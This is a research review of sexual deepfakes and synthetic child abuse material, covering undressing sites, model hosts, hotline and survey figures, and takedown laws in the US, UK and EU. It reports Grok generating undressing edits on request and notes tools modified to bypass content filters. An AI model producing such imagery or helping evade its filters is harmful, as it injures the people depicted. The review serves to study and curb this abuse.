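The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while half of the accounts uploaded only one each. On MrDeepFakes, 657 of about 1,880 uploaders posted 95 per cent of the videos. Banning the most prolific account would have removed about 3 per cent of the models, and banning the most prolific named producer on MrDeepFakes would have cut the forum's output by a similar share. A platform would have to ban hundreds of people to remove most of the material directly, though banning a producer who attracts requests or teaches others might also have indirect effects.

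### Undressing websites

Someone who doesn't want to install software or wait for a stranger can use an undressing website. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of these sites in July 2024, following the steps a new customer would. They found the sites through charities' lists and online articles ranking them. Two researchers assessed the first ten sites separately and largely agreed, and one of them then assessed the rest.

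Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine also advertised placing the person in a sexual scene. Some let customers choose the result from a menu instead of typing a description. Half stated in their terms that the user needed the consent of the person in the photograph, and seven mentioned this while a customer was using the site, but none verified consent. Six sites never asked whether the user was an adult.

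The lowest paid tier cost 31 cents a picture on average, and the cheapest site charged 6 cents. Free versions usually produced blurred pictures or added a large visible watermark, which encouraged people to pay. Eight sites paid promoters a share of the revenue from customers they brought in. Five let other businesses resell their undressing service, so several sites can use the same model.

For ethical reasons, Gibson and colleagues did not upload any photographs, so they recorded what the sites advertised, not what the sites delivered. They also could not determine how many people used the sites.

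*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harm, identified 181 websites in March 2026 that could turn a photograph of a real person into sexual imagery. These sites received about 40 million unique visitors a month. That total may count people who visited several sites more than once, and many visitors may have left without making anything. It also includes visitors to general editing and face-swapping sites that had failed to prevent such use, so it does not show how many people made sexual imagery.

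### Safeguards at the hosted services

Most of the safeguards described so far work only if the operator wants them, so they don't stop undressing websites or many people who run open-weight models at home. For example, Han and colleagues found nine modified versions of one free face-swapping program circulating on MrDeepFakes, seven of which bypassed the program's filter against sexual content.

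Checks at mainstream services still matter for people who would use whatever tool is most convenient. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and the end of March 2026, most of them from the weeks around New Year. After Grok appeared to stop complying, the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Many people evidently stopped asking because it no longer worked, though the decline must also have been partly due to the trend fading, and some people may have switched to an undressing site.

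### Safeguards at the companies in between

Undressing websites depend on other companies to bring in customers, take payments and keep the sites online. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* maps these dependencies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian drew on more than 100 sources to sort the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles: creating the pictures, distributing them, helping people find the tools, supplying infrastructure and collecting money. The map helps show which part of the system a law or company policy would affect. It contains no measurements of its own, so it can't show which part matters most. The researchers call for studies of how action on one part affects the others.

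In the survey of 181 sites, the ten busiest received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. Search engines supplied 25 per cent of the visits, links from other websites 16 per cent, and social media and display advertising together about 6 per cent. Slightly more than half were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. Removing the sites from search results would mostly affect people who had not yet found one. But some direct visitors must have first discovered the site through a search, so removal could eventually reduce visits by more than 25 per cent.

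Search companies had not done this by the time of the survey. A simple query on Google, Bing or Yahoo returned links to undressing tools on the first page, often through articles recommending them. Six AI chatbots refused to list such tools when the researchers asked, including those of Google and Microsoft, whose search engines displayed them.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. This suggests that the stores removed or hid apps that advertised undressing. Such searches would miss photo editors and face-swapping apps that can undress people in photos but don't advertise it.

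Payment companies have less control over these sites than the checkout pages suggest. Many of the 181 sites displayed the name or logo of a well-known payment company, but the researchers did not verify that those companies processed payments. On 28 sites they examined closely, they found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a bank or card network to see what the customer is buying. Two years earlier, 17 of the 20 sites in the smaller study accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Cutting off cards would probably deter some casual customers, since paying in cryptocurrency takes more effort, but it would not close most of the sites.

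Hosting is more concentrated. One company delivered or protected the pages of 104 of the 181 sites and a second served another 28, which together make up almost three-quarters of the sites. Nothing suggests that either company knew what these customers were doing. The researchers also identified at least 12 groups of sites that each appeared to share an operator. If both companies refused to serve these sites, they would disrupt most of the market at once, but operators can switch suppliers quickly, so other suppliers would have to refuse them too.

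Governments can also seize a site's domain name. In June 2026, US authorities did this to two sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026).

### Safeguards for models that people run at home

These companies can do little about someone who has already downloaded a model, because that person needs no website, payment or further search. The best time to intervene is earlier, when someone uploads the model for others to use.

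Hosts can screen the models that users upload. The image-model site studied in *Deepfakes on Demand* reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce CSAM, and the researchers found no model there for making photorealistic pictures of children. But the site also hosted thousands of models of identifiable women. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts should require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. Checking consent would be easier for a host than for an editing service, because there are thousands of models of real people but billions of photographs.

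Removing a model after its release works poorly. Nearly all the sexual models that the forum's users shared came through a single archive that keeps copies of models other sites have taken down. Of the models in that archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

Restricting access to computing power is another way to limit deepfakes, because training a model or making a video needs a powerful chip that many people do not own. In May 2022, Google banned people from using its free online computing service to train deepfake models. MrDeepFakes members soon found ways around the ban, but they complained of interruptions and had trouble finding a free replacement. Han and colleagues concluded from such discussions that the ban had made deepfakes harder to produce without stopping them, and might have discouraged people with less money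 or skill. They had no count of videos from before and after the ban to test this. Access to computing power is probably less of an obstacle now, because ordinary gaming computers can run many newer models.

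## Surveys, hotline reports and case records

Counts of forum posts and downloadable models miss pictures that circulate only in a school, a workplace or a relationship. Surveys reach some of the people in those pictures, and hotlines receive reports from victims and from companies that find the material. Together they show who is harmed and roughly how often.

### How many people have been depicted

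The largest survey of adults, by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2 per cent of respondents said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. The survey predates most of the one-photograph tools described earlier, so the rate may now be higher.

Sexual deepfakes were then a small part of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes sharing real intimate pictures and threatening to share them. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a finding by Umbach and colleagues that 22.6 per cent of 16,000 people had experienced some form of this abuse. The rate was 33 per cent among people under 35 and 38.5 per cent among LGBTQ+ people.

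Careless answers can distort a rate as low as 2.2 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent and about 1.2 per cent of the other respondents ticked "yes" by mistake, the survey would show 2.2 per cent. The same mistakes would barely change a rate of 22.6 per cent. Surveys also miss cases, because people can't report a picture they have never heard of, and some who know about one won't disclose it.

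Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) has the most detailed recent survey questions for young people about deepfakes. Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against the sexual abuse of children, surveyed 1,003 minors in November and December 2025 and put its deepfake questions to the 657 aged 13 to 17. Four per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had "used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them. Two per cent said they had made one of somebody else. Seven per cent said they had seen one of another child, and a further 13 per cent were not sure, perhaps because they could not tell whether a nude picture was real.

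The margin of error on the 4 per cent would be about 1.5 percentage points for a random sample of 657. But Thorn used an opt-in panel and recruited minors through their parents, so the real uncertainty is larger. Thorn acknowledges that young people who have suffered severe harm or live in unsupportive homes may be less likely to take part.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, worked with the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL to run nationally representative household surveys of children aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. That total is scaled up from survey answers and is not a count of reported cases. In some of the countries the rate was 1 in 25, but the average across all 11 must be lower. UNICEF's announcement does not give the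 question's wording.

### How the question changes the answer

Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, shows how much the results depend on the wording of the question. About 2 per cent of the young people had made a deepfake nude of someone else. Among the teenagers, 6 per cent had been depicted in one, and about 12 per cent, or 1 in 8, personally knew someone who had been.

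These answers are consistent. If one boy in a school of 1,000 pupils makes a fake nude picture of one girl and nearly everybody hears about it, then 0.1 per cent of the pupils have made such a picture, 0.1 per cent have been depicted, and nearly 100 per cent know of a case. Answers to a "know of" question therefore reflect both how common the abuse is and how far news of it has spread.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Yes |
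|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, published 2024 | More than 16,000 adults, ten countries | Someone generated intimate images of them | 2.2% |
| UNICEF, announced 2026 | Children aged 12 to 17, 11 countries | Being depicted in the past year | 4% in some countries |
| Thorn, 2025 | 657 US teenagers | Ever being depicted, as far as they knew | 4% |
| Thorn, 2025 | The same teenagers | Ever making one of someone else | 2% |
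| Thorn, 2025 | The same teenagers | Ever seeing one of another child | 7% |
| Thorn, 2024 | Teenagers in a survey of people aged 13 to 20 | Personally knowing someone depicted | About 12% |

Refusals to answer can widen the range further. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes and Young People*, 11 per cent of 1,040 US minors surveyed in 2023 believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nude pictures of other children, and another 10 per cent preferred not to say. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reported this as "at least 1 in 9 students, and as many as 1 in 5". The higher figure assumes that everyone who declined to answer would have said yes.

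None of the questions in the table covers whether anyone shared the picture. A teenager counts as a maker for creating a picture, even if they keep it private, but not for forwarding a classmate's picture to 50 people.

In Thorn's newest survey, 5 per cent of boys and 2 per cent of girls said they had been depicted in a deepfake nude. This is surprising because women and girls make up nearly all the people in the collections that researchers have examined. If the sample had about equal numbers of boys and girls, those percentages represent roughly 16 boys and 7 girls. The difference may be due to chance, or boys may be victims of joke pictures and extortion that those collections miss. Girls were slightly more likely than boys to say they had made a deepfake nude (3 per cent against 1 per cent), but these percentages represent even fewer people.

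### Why 1.5 million reports are not 1.5 million fakes

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report any CSAM they become aware of. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 total, in figures rounded down:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
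|---|---|
| Material submitted by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing synthetic CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
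| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Amazon had been scanning its AI training data. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, relays Amazon's statement that none of the 380,000 reports the company filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. Amazon also told reporters that it deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The 1.1 million reports therefore reveal a problem with training data but do not measure how often people make synthetic CSAM.

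Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain, six times the 2024 total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that this figure counts tips, not victims or images. The most useful figure is in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which says more than 182,000 reports involved people possessing, making or trying to make synthetic CSAM.

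Any hotline total depends on several things at once:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share reported + mistaken reports

If a company with 10,000 incidents a year starts scanning uploads and detects 20 per cent of those incidents instead of 5 per cent, its reports will quadruple even though the amount of abuse hasn't changed. Changes in the law have a similar effect. After a 2024 US law required companies to report child sex trafficking, reports of it rose by 323 per cent in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase largely to the new requirement.

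### Synthetic CSAM found by the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, checks each picture against UK law. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic synthetic images and videos for 2025, about 15 per cent more than in 2024. Parts of that total changed by larger amounts, in opposite directions. Figures for still pictures in 2026 come from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

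| Synthetic CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | Not given |
| Still pictures | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not given |

Reports more than doubled in 2025, but the number of still pictures fell by a third. Some people may have switched from pictures to videos as open video models improved, which IWF analysts say they have seen. But the IWF also says its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A single report can lead to a few pictures or to thousands. The
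 claim "more in six months than in the whole of last year" is correct for 2026, but it makes the comparison with 2025, which was a low year for still pictures.

Synthetic pictures made up 1 per cent of the CSAM pictures that the IWF acted on in 2025, and 97 per cent of the synthetic ones showed girls, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The true share of synthetic pictures could be higher. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) explains that analysts identify them by signs such as obvious mistakes, and these signs are disappearing. The IWF now sees synthetic pictures that are grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs.

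Children's own reports are fewer, but they come directly from the people pictured. In the first half of 2026, young people in the UK made 420 reports about sexual pictures of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that pictures in 268 of these 420 reports met the legal definition of CSAM. The rise may partly reflect growing awareness of the reporting service, and "faked" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

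### From an ordinary photograph to harm

In schools, the abuse usually involves a pupil putting an existing photograph of a classmate through an undressing app and sharing the result. NCMEC is tracking such cases across the United States. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that schools have reported them too, with mostly female victims, and that 17 US educators in a small study were increasingly concerned.

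Strangers can also use generated explicit pictures for extortion. Extortion over intimate pictures used to depend on persuading a child to send one, but refusing no longer removes the threat. NCMEC has seen cases in which the child refused, and the offender then generated an explicit picture of that child and threatened to use it unless the child sent real ones. Financial extortion over intimate pictures, real or fake, mostly targets teenage boys, and NCMEC knows of at least three dozen in the United States who took their own lives as a result. It does not say how many of those cases involved AI.

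Victims often know the person responsible. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of synthetic CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. *Traces of Abuse* reports that among adults, current and former partners are the most common perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse in general. Their victims may have little chance of keeping photographs away from them.

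Offenders also use AI to alter old CSAM, so that a person whose abuse ended years ago appears in new pictures. The IWF found subscription services that let customers generate pictures from ready-made AI models of children, some clearly based on known victims.

### What a victim can do

Young people in the UK can use Report Remove even before a picture has spread. The IWF runs the service with Childline, a counselling service. If the picture meets the legal definition of CSAM, the IWF works to have it removed and to block new uploads, while Childline offers support. NCMEC's Take It Down service is available in 36 languages and covers explicit pictures taken before the person turned 18, whether real or made with AI. It gives participating platforms a digital fingerprint of each picture, which they can use to find and remove copies. In 2025 people asked Take It Down for help with more than 273,000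 images and videos.

Such a service can weaken an extortionist's threat, because the victim can block the picture before anyone posts it. It works only on participating platforms, and a newly generated picture needs a new fingerprint. It may also be too slow when pictures spread at a school. In 2025, platforms took 2.6 days on average to remove pictures after NCMEC asked them to, long enough for every classmate to see them. Neither service covers pictures of people as adults. For those, adults can use StopNCII.org, a service run by the British charity SWGfL that also shares fingerprints with participating platforms and accepts synthetic pictures.

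### Effects on victims

Victims of sexual deepfakes suffer emotional distress and are humiliated in front of people they know, according to earlier research summarised in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Some also face extortion, harassment and stalking, because the pictures often circulate with a name or other identifying details. The paper adds that the abuse silences people. *Traces of Abuse* reports that victims of image-based abuse trust strangers less and may change how they behave online.

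These findings show that the harm can be serious, but not how often each effect occurs. Interview studies rely on people who are willing to talk, and much of the research concerns real intimate pictures rather than deepfakes. One of the works cited for the effects of deepfakes dates from 2017, before deepfakes were widespread. A convincing fake probably causes similar humiliation, though a victim of a real leak may also have to cope with betrayal by someone they trusted with the picture.

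The consequences also depend on how other people react. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), the women mainly feared that a fake would spread quickly and pass as credible evidence. A label or a reliable detector would help more with that fear than with humiliation. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, argues that weak institutional responses and the norms of online communities help make such abuse seem normal.

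Many more people fear this abuse than experience it. In some of the countries that UNICEF studied, up to two-thirds of children worried that someone could use AI to make fake sexual pictures of them. In another survey of young people, three in five worried about inappropriate AI pictures, according to The Independent's *Teenagers increasingly concerned about AI being used to create photos of them* (2026). These surveys do not establish whether this worry leads them to post fewer photographs or avoid public roles.

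### Violent, hateful and political pictures

A search for surveys and case records found no comparable rates for violent, hateful or political fakes. Hotlines collect reports of CSAM because it is illegal and companies have to report it, but no similar system covers, for example, a fake picture of a politician at a crime scene. *My body is not your Porn* mentions defamation and impersonation of politicians and celebrities among the harms of deepfakes but does not measure them.

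The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic. This suggests that sexual abuse is the most common use, but it doesn't show which use causes the most harm. One fake video of a riot could reach millions of people, while a fake nude might reach 30 classmates and mainly harm one of them. The laboratory tests described earlier show that generators can produce violent and hateful pictures, but how often those pictures hurt anyone is largely unmeasured.

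### The missing record of tools and inputs

Victims rarely know which generator an abuser used, and Thorn did not ask about it. Companies also leave this out of their reports. NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved in 133,000 of the AI-related reports in 2025. More than half of xAI's reports that year lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred, though NCMEC notes that the company's reporting improved in early 2026.

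The 145,000 reports "without text prompts included" could be cases where the user typed nothing, or cases where the company did not attach what the user typed. They therefore do not reliably show that removing the text box would do little good. If many users did type nothing, the result would fit the channel argument, because they supplied a CSAM file that already contained the harmful content. Screening uploads would then matter more than removing the text box.

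The evidence on combining images is just as thin. The IWF observes that users can now instruct a model to combine parts of several pictures into a realistic new scene, so a one-image limit would remove a feature that is relevant to abuse. The IWF does not report how many cases involved this feature. It also describes undressing tools that can turn one publicly available picture into a sexual video, which a one-image limit would not affect.

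Even if researchers knew which generator was used, they could not tell from that alone whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm. A better filter at a mainstream service would not have helped the victim of a boy who used an undressing website. A filter might have stopped a boy who used the mainstream service, or he might have tried an undressing website next.

Hotlines could learn more by asking companies whether the user supplied text, how many pictures went into the request and whether a filter had flagged it. Companies would have to answer these questions more carefully than they fill in the current forms. In October 2023, NCMEC added an option to its reporting form for marking files as AI-generated. By the end of 2025, companies had used it for just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's own staff had identified more than 158,000.

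## Natural experiments and early evidence on bans and takedown rules

A natural experiment can sometimes show what a rule achieved when case records cannot. When a law passes or a site closes on a known date, researchers can compare what follows with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Two such events occurred a week apart in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, real or synthetic, and requires platforms to remove it on request. On 5 May, MrDeepFakes closed, which its operators blamed on a service provider's permanent withdrawal.

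In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other forums. They found no lasting fall in sexual deepfake activity, and most of their measures of it rose.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead if the whole forum was growing. The synthetic control method estimates the expected level from other parts of the same forum. Suppose a forum has a deepfake section and two other sexual sections, P and Q, which the shock should not affect. Software searches for the mix of P and Q that best matched the deepfake section before the shock. The shares in the mix cannot be negative and must add up to one. Here the best mix is

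expected posts = 0.6 × P + 0.4 × Q

| Week | Posts in P | Posts in Q | Expected from the mix | Posts in the deepfake section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | 100 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 2, before | 120 | 200 | 152 | 151 |
| 3, before | 110 | 220 | 154 | 155 |
| 4, after | 130 | 210 | 162 | 200 |

The mix tracks the deepfake section closely for three weeks, then falls 38 posts short of it. Those 38 posts are the estimated effect.

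To check whether such a gap could be a fluke, researchers run a placebo test. They pretend that the shock hit section P, build a mix for P from other sections, and do the same for every section in turn. For each one they calculate

ratio = average squared gap after the shock / average squared gap before it

In the example, the deepfake section's ratio is 1,444 / 0.67, or about 2,200. If that is the highest ratio among N sections, the p-value is 1/N, because the section would have a 1 in N chance of ranking first if the shock had no effect and all sections were equally likely to do so. With ten sections, the p-value cannot fall below 0.100, however large the effect.

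### Three forums over 48 weeks

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected data from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, including 23 weeks after the shock. Their sources were a board for sexual requests on 4chan, a large anonymous forum, and two sites for sharing sexual pictures, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. Each week they counted new posts and, where usernames were visible, newly active contributors (people who had not posted in the previous two months). They compared these with counts from sections with other sexual material.

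| Forum and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
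| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan board received about 10,000 posts a week, including replies, so an extra 3,294 is a large rise. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the board and judged that 86.1 per cent requested a sexual deepfake. Users often described the person they wanted depicted as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate, and most of the people seemed to be private individuals.

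The paper marks the 4chan result as significant because its p-value, 0.100, was the lowest the test could give. The board departed from its expected path more than any other, but calling the result significant is generous because a test with only ten boards could not provide strong evidence.

Activity stayed at or above the expected level in six of the seven series. The exception, celebrity pictures on Website B, could be due to chance or to labelling. Users there choose their own labels, and some may have switched from "Celebrities" to "AI-generated", which would also explain part of the rise in AI-generated posts.

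### Other explanations for the rise

The study cannot separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure, and the two may have had opposite effects. For example, if the closure had sent 800 posts a week to another forum while the Act deterred 100, the forum would have shown a rise of 700, and the Act would have looked useless even though it had worked. In places the paper attributes the increases to the Act's passage alone, which its design does not support. According to its own limitations section, the effects of individual events cannot be isolated.

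Website A's rise also began too early, as it was visible by mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Moving the start of the analysis to that date gave a similar gap of 762.7 posts a week, but could not show what caused it. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote, so the board was still recovering from the outage when the vote took place.

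Perhaps the most serious problem is that generators were improving. The comparison sections mostly contain real photographs and videos, so a better image editor would increase posts in the AI sections but not in the others, and the difference would look like an effect of the shock. On Website B, AI-generated posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply until mid-July. A new tool would explain that delay at least as well as a vote in April.

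The Act may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate pictures as well. If it discouraged people from posting those, the expected level would be too low and the gap too large.

### Displacement and the total amount of abuse

The three forums could all have grown while the total number of posts fell. If MrDeepFakes had been receiving 300 posts a week and 200 of them moved elsewhere, every surviving forum could have grown even though 100 posts a week had disappeared. The study did not measure the output lost when MrDeepFakes closed or what people made in private.

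The size of the rise suggests that displacement explains only part of it. The 42,986 videos counted on MrDeepFakes in late 2023 had accumulated over almost six years, or about 140 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. The comparison is rough, because a post may contain one picture or many, and uploads to MrDeepFakes may have sped up before it closed. Neither number measures how many people saw the material, and some of MrDeepFakes' large audience may never have looked for a replacement.

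Activity has moved to other sites after earlier restrictions. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to two US laws passed in 2018 against online sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within weeks, but within months advertising and visits had increased on offshore sites. The wider research they review is mixed, and some bans did reduce activity on the platform that imposed them.

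The study's data cover about four months of the Act's criminal ban and none of its takedown duty. The ban took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but platforms had another year to prepare for the takedown duty, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the forums were removing deepfakes during those four months.

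Their notes on the forums suggest how much difference the takedown duty could make. Website A offers no way to request removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Website B seems to honour requests. 4chan accepts them, but posts there disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request.

### When a model-sharing site removed real people

During the same weeks, in May 2025, the image-model site described earlier banned models that recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to a general repository. People who had lost their usual source of models may have turned to the forums instead, which is one more reason to doubt that the Act or the closure of MrDeepFakes caused the rise there.

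In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) looked for such a move in 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, dated 9 June to 21 November 2025. Sharing of models and other resources on 4chan peaked in July and August, which they describe as possible displacement. Their data start after the ban, so they cannot compare the peak with pre-ban levels.

The ban probably made such models harder to find. In more than five months of 4chan comments, Medeiros and colleagues found 156 add-on models depicting 141 female celebrities, far fewer than users had uploaded to the model-sharing site in December 2024 alone. These counts are not strictly comparable, and people also trade models in private chats and through the archive of deleted models described earlier. Even so, the 5,000 rescued models are far fewer than the 34,439 that researchers had counted on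 the site by the end of 2024, though they may well have been the most popular.

The site did not fully enforce its earlier rules. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found 323 requests for pictures or models of real people among 4,847 paid requests posted over 14 months. Some were for explicit material, which the site already prohibited.

Medeiros and colleagues also find that moderators could target users who shared guides and answered beginners' questions. These users were linked to 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer went on to make images. Removing them might slow recruitment, although some beginners were presumably determined enough to learn elsewhere.

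Evidence on other interventions is thinner. Undressing apps disappeared from app-store searches between March and June 2026, as described earlier, which shows that the stores acted, but nobody has published figures on how much people used the apps before and after. A search also found no study of whether lawsuits against undressing services reduce their use.

### The US takedown duty since May 2026

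The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the takedown duty on 19 May 2026, which requires platforms to remove an intimate picture and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies beforehand, including Meta, TikTok and X, and opened a website for complaints. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

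The FTC has also used the duty against undressing services. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) describes letters telling 12 of them to comply immediately or face legal action. The duty covers these sites because the Act defines platforms to include services that regularly publish or host NCII, as well as those built around users' posts (National Law Review).

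It is an awkward tool for the purpose, because an undressing site can satisfy the takedown duty by setting up a removal process and answering requests while it continues to make pictures. A victim can hardly ask for the removal of a picture the site sent privately to a customer, because she may not know it exists. The letters may still matter if they persuade operators, or the companies that serve them, that the business has become too risky.

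In September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). A search found FTC warning letters but no FTC lawsuit under the Act, and no figures on how many images platforms had removed or how quickly. Without those figures, nobody outside the platforms can tell whether the 48-hour limit has reduced how long images stay online.

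American laws against the tools themselves face a constitutional obstacle. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law on free-speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns undressing apps and the way people used Grok, but argues that the law is almost certainly unconstitutional because it is so broad.

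### British offences and hash matching

Britain has made creating the picture an offence, even if nobody shares it. That law has been in force since 6 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, and courts can impose an unlimited fine. The ministerial *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) also lists an offence of requesting such a picture of an adult. The requesting offence matters on forums where one person supplies the photograph and another makes the deepfake.

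The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a nudification tool. It also requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Parliament passed the Act in April. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date it takes effect, although parts of a British Act often start on different dates. A platform that removes images too slowly could pay up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or lose access to the British market, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Individuals can also be criminally liable, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Hanna Basha, a lawyer for a victim of image abuse, asked why the limit was not 24 or 12 hours, and added that many victims cannot find where to report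 an image.

The British regulator, Ofcom, also wants platforms to stop known pictures from coming back. Hash matching compares an uploaded picture's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of pictures that victims have reported. In one simple version, software shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. It then counts the places where two fingerprints differ:

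match if number of differences ≤ t

A compressed copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in 3 places, and an unrelated picture's in about 32. With the limit t set at 8, the software would catch the copy and ignore the unrelated picture. A higher limit catches more heavily altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Systems in use have more elaborate fingerprints, but the same trade-off applies.

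Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends a shared database such as StopNCII, and describes matching "the same or similar versions" of a picture. This covers more than the American duty, which applies only to identical copies. The measure applies to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, including some small ones, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*. Matching cannot catch a new deepfake until someone has reported it.

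The measure came into force on 30 September 2026, and the early results cover only compliance. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom had been in contact with 25 high-risk services. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, several had blocked visitors from the UK, and Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. Blocking UK visitors makes a victim's neighbours or colleagues less likely to see her picture, but the picture stays online for people in other countries.

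### The European Union's ban on the tools

On 2 December 2026, a ban in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect. It prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers pictures, video and audio. A parallel ban covers systems that produce CSAM, with very narrow exceptions, for instance for the police.

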